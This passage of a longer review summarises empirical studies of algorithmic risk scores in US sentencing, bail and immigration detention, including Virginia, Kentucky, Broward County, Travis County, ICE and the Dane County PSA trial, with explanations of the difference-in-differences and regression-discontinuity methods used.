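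Stevenson and Doleac define young defendants as those under 23, because the tradition of leniency toward the young does not extend to people in their late twenties. In the working paper, older defendants were 15 percentage points more likely to be classed as low risk than young defendants with the same recommended sentence under the guidelines.

Judges often declined to follow the score for young defendants. Among defendants with the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge, the young received sentences about 23 percent shorter, according to the *Online Appendix*. The working paper found that judges were also 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert a young defendant than an older one, whether or not diversion was recommended.

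Even so, the instrument made things worse for young defendants relative to older ones. To measure this, Stevenson and Doleac added a third comparison to the difference-in-differences:

effect on the young = (change for young − change for older, among eligible defendants) − (change for young − change for older, among ineligible defendants)

Subtracting the change among ineligible cases removes any general shift in how judges treated young defendants. After this adjustment, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 to 5 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences became 10 to 16 percent longer. The ranges reflect different choices of years and comparison groups, and the sentence-length estimates are less certain. Before the instrument was introduced, 73 percent of eligible defendants under 23 went to jail or prison, compared with 79 percent of all eligible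 defendants, so the change removed much of the leniency young defendants had received.

Judges reduced the score's effect on young defendants but did not eliminate it. If judges are reluctant to jail people because they are young, a score that relies heavily on youth to identify the riskiest defendants cannot reduce crime by as much as its designers hoped.

### Racial gaps, statewide and in the most responsive courts

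The nonviolent score does not include race, but several of its inputs differ by race. In the working paper, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be classed as low risk than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. Earlier incarceration contributed most to the gap in scores, followed by employment, gender and marital status.

Statewide, the instrument had no detectable effect on the racial gap in sentencing. The appendix estimates of the change in Black defendants' chance of incarceration relative to white defendants' range from a 3-percentage-point fall to no change, and none is statistically significant. The working paper could not rule out an increase of up to 12 percent in the relative length of Black defendants' sentences. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the gap did not widen because judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly without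 the score.

Black defendants continued to receive harsher sentences, about 12 percent longer in fiscal 2003 and 2004 with the score, guideline sentence and judge held equal. The difference was about 15 percent before Stevenson and Doleac accounted for which judge heard the case, so most of it arose between defendants sentenced by the same judge. In Kentucky, by contrast, the gap that opened after the 2011 law came mainly from differences between judges.

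The racial gap widened in the courts that used the score most. The working paper measures how much each judge's decisions changed at the cutoff and repeats the analysis for judges with an above-median change. In their courts, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants, and their sentences lengthened by about 17 percent. The incarceration estimate is only marginally significant.

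Part of the increase came from Black defendants' higher scores. The rest came from judges being more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants with the same scores. The result is tentative because the change at the cutoff is a noisy measure of how much a judge uses the score, and judges who respond to the score may differ from others in ways the records do not show. Stevenson and Doleac call the result a red flag and decline to generalize from it.

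A second study, by the management scholar Yi-Jen Ho, did find a racial difference statewide in how judges applied the recommendation. According to Tulane University's press release *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), Ho examined more than 50,000 Virginia drug, fraud and larceny convictions. When the instrument recommended an alternative to custody, Black defendants were 6 percent less likely to get probation than similar white defendants, and their jail terms were about a month longer. This is consistent with Stevenson and Doleac's statewide result, because they tested whether the racial gap changed when the score was introduced, while Ho tested whether judges now apply its recommendations equally. A gap that existed before the score would produce both findings.

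### What full adherence would have done

Stevenson and Doleac simulated sentencing by the algorithm alone, replacing judges' sentences with those the policy implied. The policy leaves some details open, so they tested four versions in the *Online Appendix*. The versions differ in whether low-risk defendants facing prison get probation or a shorter jail term, and in how defendants above the cutoff are treated. The table gives percentage-point changes in the chance of incarceration compared with sentencing before the instrument.

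| Sentencing rule | All eligible defendants | Under 23, relative to older | Black, relative to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| What judges actually did | +1 | +4 to +5 | −3 to 0 |
| No custody for anyone classed as low risk; others keep their actual sentence | −19 | +12 | +3 |
| As above, but 12 months in jail for low-risk defendants facing prison | −7 | +8 | 0 |
| As above, but others get the average sentence for their score and guideline range | +5 | +11 | −2 |
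| No custody for anyone classed as low risk; others get that average sentence | −7 | +16 | +1 |

In three of the four versions, full adherence would have sent fewer people to jail or prison, as the legislature wanted. The exception is due to averaging. Judges gave some high scorers no jail or prison time, but averaging those few zeros with many jail terms still produces a sentence above zero, so the simulation sends nearly all high scorers to jail.

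Young defendants fare worse than they actually did in every version. Relative to older defendants, their incarceration would have increased by 8 to 16 points and their sentences would have been 23 to 74 percent longer.

The effect on Black defendants depends on the version of the policy simulated. None of the four changes in their relative chance of incarceration is statistically significant, but in the first simulation their sentences lengthen by about 18 percent relative to those of white defendants. That version gives the greatest reward for a low score, which white defendants are more likely to have. The racial gap shrinks when the policy attaches a smaller difference in punishment to the cutoff, even though the scores are the same.

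Stevenson and Doleac conclude from simulations that if judges had strictly followed the risk scores, they would have incarcerated fewer people but given young defendants longer sentences. The simulations leave out reoffending because nobody knows what the people judges jailed would have done if released.

### Judges who use the score and judges who don't

*Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) examined everyone who qualified for the nonviolent instrument in 2016 and found that 46 percent scored as low risk. Statewide, judges gave 42 percent of those low-risk people an alternative sentence, or about 19 of every 100 people who qualified. The 42 percent rate is slightly higher than Stevenson and Doleac's for the same period, but it varied greatly between individual judges and between judicial circuits.

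Garrett and Monahan also surveyed Virginia's judges. A strong majority agreed that sentencing for these offenses should take the risk of reoffending into account. But according to survey results that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half said they always or almost always considered the instrument's results, and 38 percent said they relied primarily on judicial experience. One judge called the score "another tool that aids but does not supplant judicial judgment". Another reported paying little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Some judges were not fully aware that the instrument was available. Garrett and Monahan found this unsurprising because judges got almost no training on it.

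A strong majority also said their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. A judge who overrides a low-risk score may therefore agree with it but have no treatment program to send the defendant to. Stevenson and Doleac cite research by Garrett and colleagues suggesting that judges are more likely to divert low-risk defendants in counties that offer options such as mental health treatment. Some of the variation between circuits may therefore reflect local budgets as much as judges' opinions of algorithms. Stevenson and Doleac checked whether responsive judges differed in experience, in severity or in how unequally they sentenced by race, and found no robust pattern.

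### Mistakes, or a different aim?

Virginia judges regularly made choices like sending a high-scoring 20-year-old home and a lower-scoring 45-year-old to prison. These choices would look like mistakes if the only purpose of a sentence were to prevent crime, but Stevenson and Doleac doubt that the judges were simply bad at predicting. Leniency toward the young is older than the risk assessment, and the law endorses it elsewhere. Every state has a separate justice system for juveniles, and several have raised or considered raising its upper age limit.

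Legal theory offers some support for the judges. *Assessing Risk* describes the influential idea of "limiting retributivism", associated with the criminologist Norval Morris. On this view, what a person deserves sets an upper limit on punishment, and the court may consider risk only below that limit. If young people are less to blame, their limit is lower, and a high score cannot justify going above it. The sex offender instrument fits this theory less well, because a high score raises the upper limit.

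The sentencing records are consistent with this explanation but cannot prove it, because judges who wrongly believed that young people rarely reoffend would produce the same pattern. In the working paper, Stevenson and Doleac tested directly whether judges were overriding the score because they saw risks that it missed. If so, the judges' decisions should have lined up with a second prediction built from a fuller set of records, but they did not. The test can detect only recorded information, though, and a judge may be responding to something in the courtroom.

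In Ho's study, about 14 percent of defendants reoffended when the judge followed a recommendation for an alternative sentence, against about 26 percent when the judge jailed the person instead. Ho concludes that following the advice reduces reoffending, but the same figures would appear if some judges had correctly identified the riskier people among those with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac's comparison at the score cutoff makes this second explanation more plausible. Defendants just above the cutoff spent more time in custody and were about 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years, so custody does not seem to have made people in that group more dangerous.

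Neither explanation excuses the longer sentences for Black defendants with the same score, because race, unlike youth, is not a recognized reason for mercy. Unrecorded differences, such as the terms of plea deals, might account for part of that gap, but adding a risk prediction that included race barely changed the gap.

If researchers measure only reoffending, they count every diversion of a high-scoring young person as a prediction error, even when the judge had another aim. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research probably overstated judges' errors for this reason, and so overstated the gains from replacing their judgment with a score.

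## Labels, cut-offs and decision matrices

The way a risk score is presented can change an official's decision even when the underlying prediction stays the same. Virginia judges see a checkbox on a cover sheet and have to look through the pages behind it for the score. Kentucky judges heard a single word over the phone. Elsewhere, officials get a number from 1 to 10 or the action that local policy recommends. Researchers can measure this effect where the presentation changes abruptly, either between two neighboring scores or from one day to the next.

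### One point more and a different word: Broward County

Officials in Broward County, Florida, assessed people after arrest with COMPAS, a commercial tool that draws on more than 130 questions. COMPAS turns a detailed raw score into a number from 1 to 10. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) gives the standard grouping, in which 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high.

The economist Bo Cowgill used these cut-offs in *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion* (2018) to study whether the labels affected how long people stayed in jail before trial. He compared people whose raw scores fell just on either side of a cut-off, as the Kentucky and Virginia studies did. These people have nearly identical records, so any jump in their time in jail probably comes from the label. Comparing everyone labeled medium with everyone labeled low would not isolate the label's effect,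 because medium-risk defendants have worse records and judges would probably hold them longer anyway.

This method is called a regression discontinuity. In its simplest form, the researcher fits one line to the people below the cut-off and another to the people above it:

days in jail = a + b × (1 if above the cut-off, 0 if below) + c × (distance from the cut-off) + d × (distance from the cut-off, if above)

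The number b is the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. Suppose low-risk defendants spend eight days in jail on average and medium-risk defendants spend 25. At the cut-off, the line for the low group has climbed to 14 days and the line for the medium group starts at 21, so crossing the cut-off adds seven days. The other ten days of the difference reflect the gradual rise in detention as records get worse.

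The method assumes that nothing else relevant changes at the cut-off, and it provides little information about people whose scores are far from it. In Broward, the number on the form also changes at the cut-off, from 4 to 5, so a jump there combines the effects of the number and the label.

Cowgill found that defendants just above a cut-off spent roughly one to four weeks longer in detention than those just below it. Black defendants' detention was also more sensitive to the cut-offs than white defendants'.

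That difference matters more because the two groups are not equally likely to be above a cut-off. Suppose 60 of every 100 Black defendants and 40 of every 100 white defendants score above it. If crossing it added five days for everyone, it would add three days to the average Black defendant's stay and two days to the average white defendant's, a gap of one day. If it added ten days for Black defendants and five for white defendants, the averages would rise by six days and two days, and the gap would be four. (This assumes that the jump applies to everyone above the cut-off, which the method can't establish.)

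The inputs to a risk score affect who crosses a cut-off. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, found that data on Broward defendants' neighborhoods barely improved the predictions but substantially widened the differences in scores by race and economic status. If labels lengthen detention, using neighborhood data keeps some defendants in jail longer for almost no gain in accuracy.

There are two reasons to be careful with the Broward results. First, Cowgill used records that the news organization ProPublica had collected for its 2016 investigation of COMPAS. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had wrongly kept 998 rearrested people in its two-year files, which raised the apparent rearrest rate from about 36 percent to 45 percent. This error distorts rearrest rates more than counts of days in jail. Second, and more directly relevant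 to Cowgill's question, only 69 percent of defendants were assessed on the day they entered jail or the day after, so some judges may have made their first bail decision before a score was available.

Judge John Hurley, who oversaw most of the county's release hearings, told ProPublica, "I haven't relied on COMPAS in a couple years." Outlook India's *Machine Bias*, a reprint of the investigation, also reports only a slight correlation between higher scores and longer pretrial detention. Hurley's account and Cowgill's result could both be right, since the effect could come from earlier hearings or from other judges. A risk label could also influence a judge who believes they are ignoring it.

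Another study, *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, compared Broward's sentences before and after COMPAS, using more than ten thousand court records. It reports that judges became much less likely to confine people with low scores and much more likely to confine people with high ones. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, although the study also reports a racial bias. The racial gap can widen even when confinement falls for both groups, if it falls more for white defendants.

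### A score that arrived overnight: Travis County

Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin, introduced a risk score on January 14, 2013. It had not used one before, apart from a pilot. Afterward, about 80 percent of people booked into jail had a score. The county did not announce the exact date, so nobody could have timed an arrest around it.

The county chose a checklist from Ohio that covers age, missed court dates, earlier jail terms, employment, housing and drug use. A pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, added up the points and assigned a label of low, moderate or high risk. The officer often also recommended release or detention, and sent recommendations for release to a judge. The judge could release the defendant without requiring money, set money bail or refuse bail.

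Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, used a regression discontinuity with the launch date as the cut-off, comparing people booked shortly before it with people booked shortly after. Release without money bail rose by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, both in relative terms. In Sloan and colleagues' 2018 working paper, which has slightly different estimates, release without money bail rose by 3 to 5 percentage points and detention, defined as more than two days in jail, fell by about 3 points.

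The working paper also repeats the calculation for 910 earlier dates when nothing had changed, treating each as if it were the launch date. For about 98 percent of them, the estimated rise in release without money bail was smaller than for the real launch. The estimates cover everyone booked, including the roughly 20 percent without a score. If the policy had no effect on that group, the rise among people with a score was roughly 4 to 6 percentage points.

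In Travis County, the number of people freed was close to the number spared money bail, while in Kentucky lenient bail decisions rose much more than releases did. The effect in Travis County seems to have reached people who could not pay. The estimates for poor defendants were two to three times as large as for others, but they are too imprecise to rule out equal effects.

Violent arrests before trial did not increase. Nonviolent arrests may have risen by about 1 percentage point, but this result disappeared under some reasonable changes to the method. The study did not examine missed court dates, so it can't show the policy's full burden on the courts.

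The rise in release without money bail and the fall in detention both lasted no more than two months. Judges and pretrial staff had received training around the launch, and Sloan and colleagues suggest that they may have paid attention to the scores while the training was fresh and then stopped. Opposition to risk scores is an unlikely explanation, because 70 percent of Texas judges in a survey supported them or did not oppose them, and 55 percent of pretrial judges said the lack of a validated tool made informed release decisions harder.

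The effects in Kentucky and Virginia also faded, though over years. Gouldin (2020), in *Reforming Pretrial Decision-Making*, warned that the bail reforms of the time, including risk tools, might do too little to change how judges decide. The Travis study can't show which part of the change had the brief effect, because the score, the label, the officer's recommendation and the training all began at the same time.

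### A tool that stopped recommending release

The US Department of Homeland Security adopted a risk tool for immigration detention in 2012. Koulish and Evans (2022), in *Punishing with Impunity*, say it was meant to curb detention by limiting it to people who might flee or pose a danger. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers ran it on people in their custody. It could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor.

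On June 5, 2017, ICE removed release from the recommendations its risk tool could make and changed the tool to refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. After that, the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and after that date. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10 percent of decisions to about 5 percent. Officers could still release people by overriding the tool, but they overrode its detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, even though it made many more of them. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

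Before the 2017 change, ICE officers overrode well over half of the tool's release recommendations and almost none of its detention recommendations. *The Human Factor*, a study of officers' disagreements with the tool, cites their hostility to the Obama administration as evidence that they had their own enforcement priorities. Many may have wanted to detain people whatever the tool recommended. A release recommendation could then have worked mainly as permission for the minority of officers who were willing to release people, and the change took that permission away.

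Hausman's study can't show that the missing recommendation caused the whole fall, because ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time. Suppose the old version rates a detainee's flight risk as medium and recommends release, while the new version rates it as high and recommends detention. If the officer detains him, it could be because the officer now believes he is likelier to flee, because the tool no longer recommends release, or both. Separating the two effects would require people whose scores stayed the same while their recommendations changed. Kentucky's law created those conditions, which allowed Albright to isolate the effect of the recommendation there. The drop in referrals also complicates Hausman's comparison, because it changed how many cases went to a supervisor.

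Hausman's data also contain no information on race or nationality, so nobody can tell from them whether some groups lost more than others.

Slate's *How Automation Bias Encourages the Use of Flawed Algorithms* reports a larger drop at ICE's New York office, which chose to release about 47 percent of people designated low risk from 2013 to June 2017, and 3 percent from then until September 2019. Other policies may also have pushed toward detention in the more than two years after the change. If the scoring changed, the group designated low risk may have changed too. Hausman's estimate is a better guide to the software's effect because it focuses on the period close to the change.

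Judges who set bail are independent, while ICE officers answer to the people who control the risk assessment tool. Hausman suggests that this may have given the tool's recommendations more weight. It also meant management could reduce releases by editing the software, without announcing a new detention policy. Hausman argues that agencies should make such changes public.

### Who fills in the matrix

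In Kentucky the legislature decided which action goes with which score, and at ICE management decided. For the PSA, a local committee usually decides. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* describes a policy team that includes people from government and community organizations and works by consensus. The team first studies the state's pretrial law and the research on what helps people return to court. It then matches actions to scores, taking local policy and available resources into account.

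The US Department of Justice's Bureau of Justice Assistance gives an example of a decision matrix from Mesa County, Colorado, that combines risk with the seriousness of the charge. Each cell has one preferred outcome, and the cell for low risk and a minor charge suggests release with minimal conditions. The bureau recommends a simple matrix and notes that the risk score already includes criminal history. A committee that adds criminal history as a separate reason for strictness would count it twice.

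Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) advises keeping both money bail and detention out of the matrix, although Dane County's includes cash bail. It also tells counties to validate the PSA on their own cases and revalidate it every few years. Validation tests the predictions but can't establish whether a committee has put the right action in a box of the matrix.

The invented matrix below sorts 1,000 defendants by their scores on the PSA's two six-point scales. Each box gives the number of people in it and the recommended level of supervision.

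| Missed-court score | New-arrest score 1–2 | New-arrest score 3–4 | New-arrest score 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 300, text reminders | 120, text reminders | 20, monthly check-in |
| 3–4 | 100, text reminders | 200, monthly check-in | 60, weekly check-in |
| 5–6 | 20, monthly check-in | 80, weekly check-in | 100, weekly check-in |

The matrix recommends text reminders for 520 people, monthly check-ins for 240 and weekly check-ins for 240.

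After a widely reported crime, the committee decides that the top new-arrest group should start at 4 instead of 5. Of the 120 people in the middle box of the first row, 50 have a new-arrest score of 4, and they move from text reminders to monthly check-ins. Of the 200 in the row below, 90 have a 4, and they move from monthly to weekly check-ins. People with a 4 in the last row already had weekly check-ins. Now 470 people get text reminders, 200 have monthly check-ins and 330 have weekly check-ins.

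The change alters 140 recommendations without altering any predictions, and the county's officers now have 90 more people to see every week. A judge who keeps ordering exactly what the old matrix recommended falls from 100 percent adherence to 86 percent.

The racial gap in recommendations can also change. Suppose 400 of the defendants are Black and 600 are white, and the original matrix recommends weekly check-ins for 110 Black defendants (27.5 percent) and 130 white defendants (about 22 percent). If 50 of the 90 people who move up to weekly check-ins are Black, the totals become 160 Black defendants (40 percent) and 170 white defendants (about 28 percent), and the gap doubles from about 6 percentage points to about 12.

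### Percentages, frequencies and second thoughts

A committee also has to choose the words and numbers on the form. The label "moderate risk" doesn't show how many people who receive it fail, so judges may imagine very different rates. A number is more precise, but its wording can also affect decisions. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor asked forensic clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41 percent refused, compared with 21 percent of those who read that similar patients had a 20 percent chance of doing so. The two statements give the same probability, but the first may make it easier to picture 20 violent people.

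Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research advises counties to report PSA results as success rates. A form would then show that 75 of 100 people like the defendant return to court and stay out of trouble, rather than that 25 do not. The clinicians' experiment makes it plausible that this would encourage release, but judges at a bail hearing may react differently from clinicians deciding about psychiatric patients.

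More explanation does not necessarily help. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) reports a study in which eight US state judges were asked to think aloud while they decided cases with a PSA report. The report included counterfactual explanations, which show how the score would differ if a fact about the defendant were different, such as having no missed court dates. The judges at first mistook the hypothetical facts for real ones. Once they understood, they ignored them because they saw their job as judging the actual defendant. Eight judges are too few to show how common that reaction is, but the objection would apply to any form that describes a hypothetical defendant.

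In *The Intuitive-Override Model*, the criminologist Matthew DeMichele and colleagues consider how to nudge judges toward using risk tools. In their model, judges make a quick, intuitive decision and sometimes correct it through slower reasoning. "Override" here means overruling one's own first impression rather than, as elsewhere, departing from a recommendation. On this account, a risk score is useful if it makes a judge reconsider.

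There is some evidence for the first half of the model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment on bail decisions in which a simple rule using only two factors best matched the decisions of about three-quarters of participants, although judges say they weigh many more. The second half is harder to test with court records. If a judge hears "low risk" and sets money bail anyway, the records would contain the same override whether the judge ignored the score and went with a first impression or considered it carefully and found a good reason to disagree.

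## Bail judges compared with the algorithm in a large US city and in Dane County, Wisconsin

The override rates in Kentucky and Virginia don't show whether judges improved on the score when they overrode it. Two research teams have studied this question for bail decisions. One compared each judge in a large city with the algorithm that the judge could override. The other ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that withheld the score from the court in half of the cases. The teams reached opposite conclusions about how well the algorithm would do by itself.

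### A city where every judge sees the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied an unnamed mid-Atlantic city whose pretrial agency began giving bail judges risk scores in the mid-2000s. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020.

Each judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The report recommended detention for anyone with the top score for new arrests, about 16 percent of cases, and release for everyone else, usually with regular check-ins. It also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, including race, gender, address and the details of the charge. A pretrial officer could note an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a witness, and recommend departing from the algorithm if a supervisor agreed. Officers did this in about 8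 percent of cases, nearly always to recommend detention.

Judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there. The judges' reliance on the report helped the researchers, because they could read most of what the judge had read.

Judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18 percent of cases. They released 54 percent of the people it recommended detaining and detained 12 percent of those it recommended releasing. The algorithm recommended release about five times as often as detention, so overrides toward detention were slightly more common, at roughly ten in every 100 cases compared with nine toward release. Angelova and colleagues count people who could not pay their bail as detained. Some overrides toward detention may therefore be cases in which the judge expected the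 defendant to pay and go home, but the defendant did not have the money.

### Estimating what detained people would have done

The study's central measure compares two groups of released defendants of the same size, one that the judge chose and one that the algorithm would have chosen:

difference = (misconduct rate among people the judge released) − (misconduct rate among people the algorithm would release at the same release rate)

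Misconduct means a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. The comparison holds the release rate fixed because a strict judge might see less misconduct than a lenient one without being any better at spotting risk. The judge's misconduct rate minus the algorithm's is zero if the judge ranks defendants as the algorithm does and only prefers a different cutoff, positive if the judge's ranking is worse, and negative if it is better.

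Court records show the misconduct rate among defendants a judge released, but not the rate if the algorithm had decided, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judge detained. Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing rate using the court's schedule. The court runs day and night and judges rotate shifts, so the time of arrest determines which judge a defendant gets. Judges who work the same shifts therefore see, on average, the same mix of defendants. The researchers checked this against the recorded characteristics of the cases and found no imbalance.

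An invented example shows how this estimates the missing outcomes. Among the 80 percent of defendants with the lowest scores, Judge Ortiz releases 80 percent, and 12 percent of those she releases commit misconduct. Judge Price releases 90 percent of this group, and 13 percent of those released commit misconduct. Because both judges see the same mix of people, the researcher can draw a line through the two results and extend it to a release rate of 100 percent. The line reaches 14 percent there, which is the estimated misconduct rate for the whole group, including the people whom Ortiz or Price detained.

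The algorithm would release this same group if it released 80 percent of all defendants. Judge Kim also releases 80 percent, and 16 percent of the defendants she chooses fail, 2 percentage points more than in the algorithm's group.

Angelova and colleagues drew such lines through the results of all 62 judges, then repeated this for a series of score cutoffs, so that each judge had an algorithm with a matching release rate. Finally, they adjusted for chance, which can make a judge with few cases look good or bad. The estimates for individual judges are mostly too noisy to show which ones did better than the algorithm, but the estimated share of judges who did better is more reliable.

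The weak point is the last stretch of the line, which covers people whom few or no judges released. That stretch is short for low-scoring defendants because many judges released nearly all of them. In a more cautious version, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, then considered the best and worst possible outcomes for everyone that judge detained. This version found that at least 87 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, close to the main estimate of 90 percent. If the researchers had ignored the assignment of judges and considered the best and worst outcomes for all detained defendants, the share could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

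### Nine judges in ten did worse

By the main estimate, 90 percent of judges released people who committed more misconduct than those the algorithm would have released. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating decisions at the same release rates would prevent about 300 offenses or missed court dates a year.

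They also estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly 100. On average, the judges' selection was slightly worse than random selection. The researchers estimate that 14.7 percent of all defendants would fail if judges released everyone, while 15.9 percent of those whom judges actually released did fail.

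The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck is unlikely to explain the differences between judges, because judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90/10 split in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, as measured by the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same underlying chance of misconduct. About a third of judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm, though they did not eliminate it, and judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were more likely to be in that third.

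### What the better judges did differently

To look for explanations, Angelova and colleagues split the judges into a likely better group and a likely worse one. They counted a judge as "better" unless there was at least a 90 percent probability that the algorithm outperformed that judge, so the better group probably includes some judges who were no better than the algorithm.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar scores, so override rates would not help a court find its best judges. Experience, gender, race, political party, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor did not help identify them either. Police work was the only background that mattered, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

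Both groups also used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way. To test this, the researchers trained a model for each group to imitate its release decisions using only those facts. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. But the judges in the better group outperformed their model, while those in the worse group did worse than theirs. Angelova and colleagues infer that the groups differ in how they handle private information, meaning facts the judge has but the algorithm lacks.

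Judges in the worse group were more reluctant to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict it. They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for people with the same score, even though the report didn't cover what a defendant could afford. Judges in the better group more often ordered supervision, or drug and alcohol conditions.

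Judges sometimes heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial on another charge. Usually a different judge had released that person, so the case gave the judge almost no information about the next defendants. After such a case, judges in the worse group nevertheless lowered their release rate by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the better group's rate did not change. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. Misconduct among those released hardly changed, so the extra strictness did little to improve safety.

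Angelova and colleagues also surveyed 28 of the judges. The better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race and gender. With so few judges, this is weak evidence, but it matches the court records. The researchers suggest training judges to focus on the useful private information, and conclude that no single rule on overrides would suit every judge.

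The better judges' use of supervision and treatment complicates that advice, because these conditions may themselves reduce misconduct. If they do, a judge could beat the algorithm by helping the people released without being better at choosing them, and the study's measure would not show the difference. A court that wanted more judges like that would need to pay for treatment places as well as training.

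### Whether judges had other aims

Bail judges, like Virginia's sentencing judges, may have reasons other than risk for departing from the score. But bail law in the city, unlike sentencing law, allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the court explicitly tells them so.

Judges may still have aims that the law does not allow, or care about some kinds of misconduct more than others. A judge who worries about violence might accept more missed court dates, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis counting only violent arrests, and then weighting each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. On the cost-weighted measure, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. A judge might also favor some groups of defendants, so they also compared judges with the algorithm separately by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In each group, at least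 74 percent of judges did worse.

These tests cover only aims that show up in the records. If a judge released a riskier defendant because jail would make that person lose a home or custody of a child, the study would count the decision as a lack of skill. Judges' reaction to an unrelated violent arrest, which faded after a few shifts, is harder to explain by a worthy aim.

Some judges want to keep their jobs, which is not a legitimate aim in bail decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow the recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and their decisions returned to normal soon afterward. This fits Albright's argument that judges use a recommendation as protection from blame, since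 releasing someone against the algorithm's advice is riskiest for a judge when voters are paying attention. Misconduct hardly changed, so following the algorithm more often did not make bail decisions noticeably more effective.

### Dane County: half the hearings without a score

Every judge in the city saw the score, so the study can't show what they would have done without it. Harvard's Access to Justice Lab tested this in Dane County from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, by showing the PSA scores and the recommendation from the county's decision matrix to the judge, prosecutor and defense lawyer only in a randomly chosen half of eligible first hearings. The judge, whose official title is commissioner, chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go home without paying anything.

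Dane County planned to print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from January 3, 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The final report on the randomized trial came out four years later.

The same lab ran a sister trial in four Utah counties, where judges make the first bail decision alone, from an online file, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests there. The table compares these with the 1,891 first arrests in Dane County that Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed, about 40 percent of that trial. The figures are rounded percentages of cases.

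| Judge's decision compared with the recommendation | Dane, score hidden | Dane, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same: release without cash bail | 54 | 57 | 13 | 18 |
| Same: stricter option | 16 | 18 | 29 | 30 |
| Judge harsher | 9 | 7 | 53 | 46 |
| Judge more lenient | 21 | 17 | 5 | 6 |

The columns with the score hidden show how often judges agreed with a recommendation they had not seen. In Dane County, they did so in 70 percent of cases. Showing them the PSA raised agreement to about 76 percent, so the score accounted for only about 6 points of it. In Utah, agreement rose by a similar amount, from about 42 to 48 percent.

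Judges in Dane County were usually more lenient than the PSA recommended, while those in Utah were far harsher. Seeing the score raised the share of Utah defendants released without cash bail from about 18 to 24 percent. In Dane County, about a quarter of defendants received cash bail whether or not judges saw the score, so the score affected who had to pay more than it affected how many did.

The lab's final report on Dane County, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), describes the same modest shift. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrests, 45 percent got a signature bond when the court saw the PSA and 58 percent when it did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. With the PSA, 28 percent of defendants were arrested again, compared with 27 percent without it. Missed court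 dates, violent arrests, days in jail and the measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

### Counting mistakes in a trial

Rearrest rates alone don't show whether judges made better decisions, because they leave out people who were given cash bail and didn't need it. The trial's researchers have tried two ways of counting these people.

The first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which a journal published in 2023, sorted defendants by what they would do under each decision. "Preventable" defendants would get into trouble only if released, "risky" ones would do so either way, and "safe" ones would not in either case. For each type, the quantity of interest is:

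effect of the PSA = (share given cash bail when the judge sees it) − (share given cash bail when the judge does not)

A helpful score would raise this share among preventable defendants and lower it among safe ones. But nobody can observe a defendant's type, so this approach requires stronger assumptions than random assignment alone.

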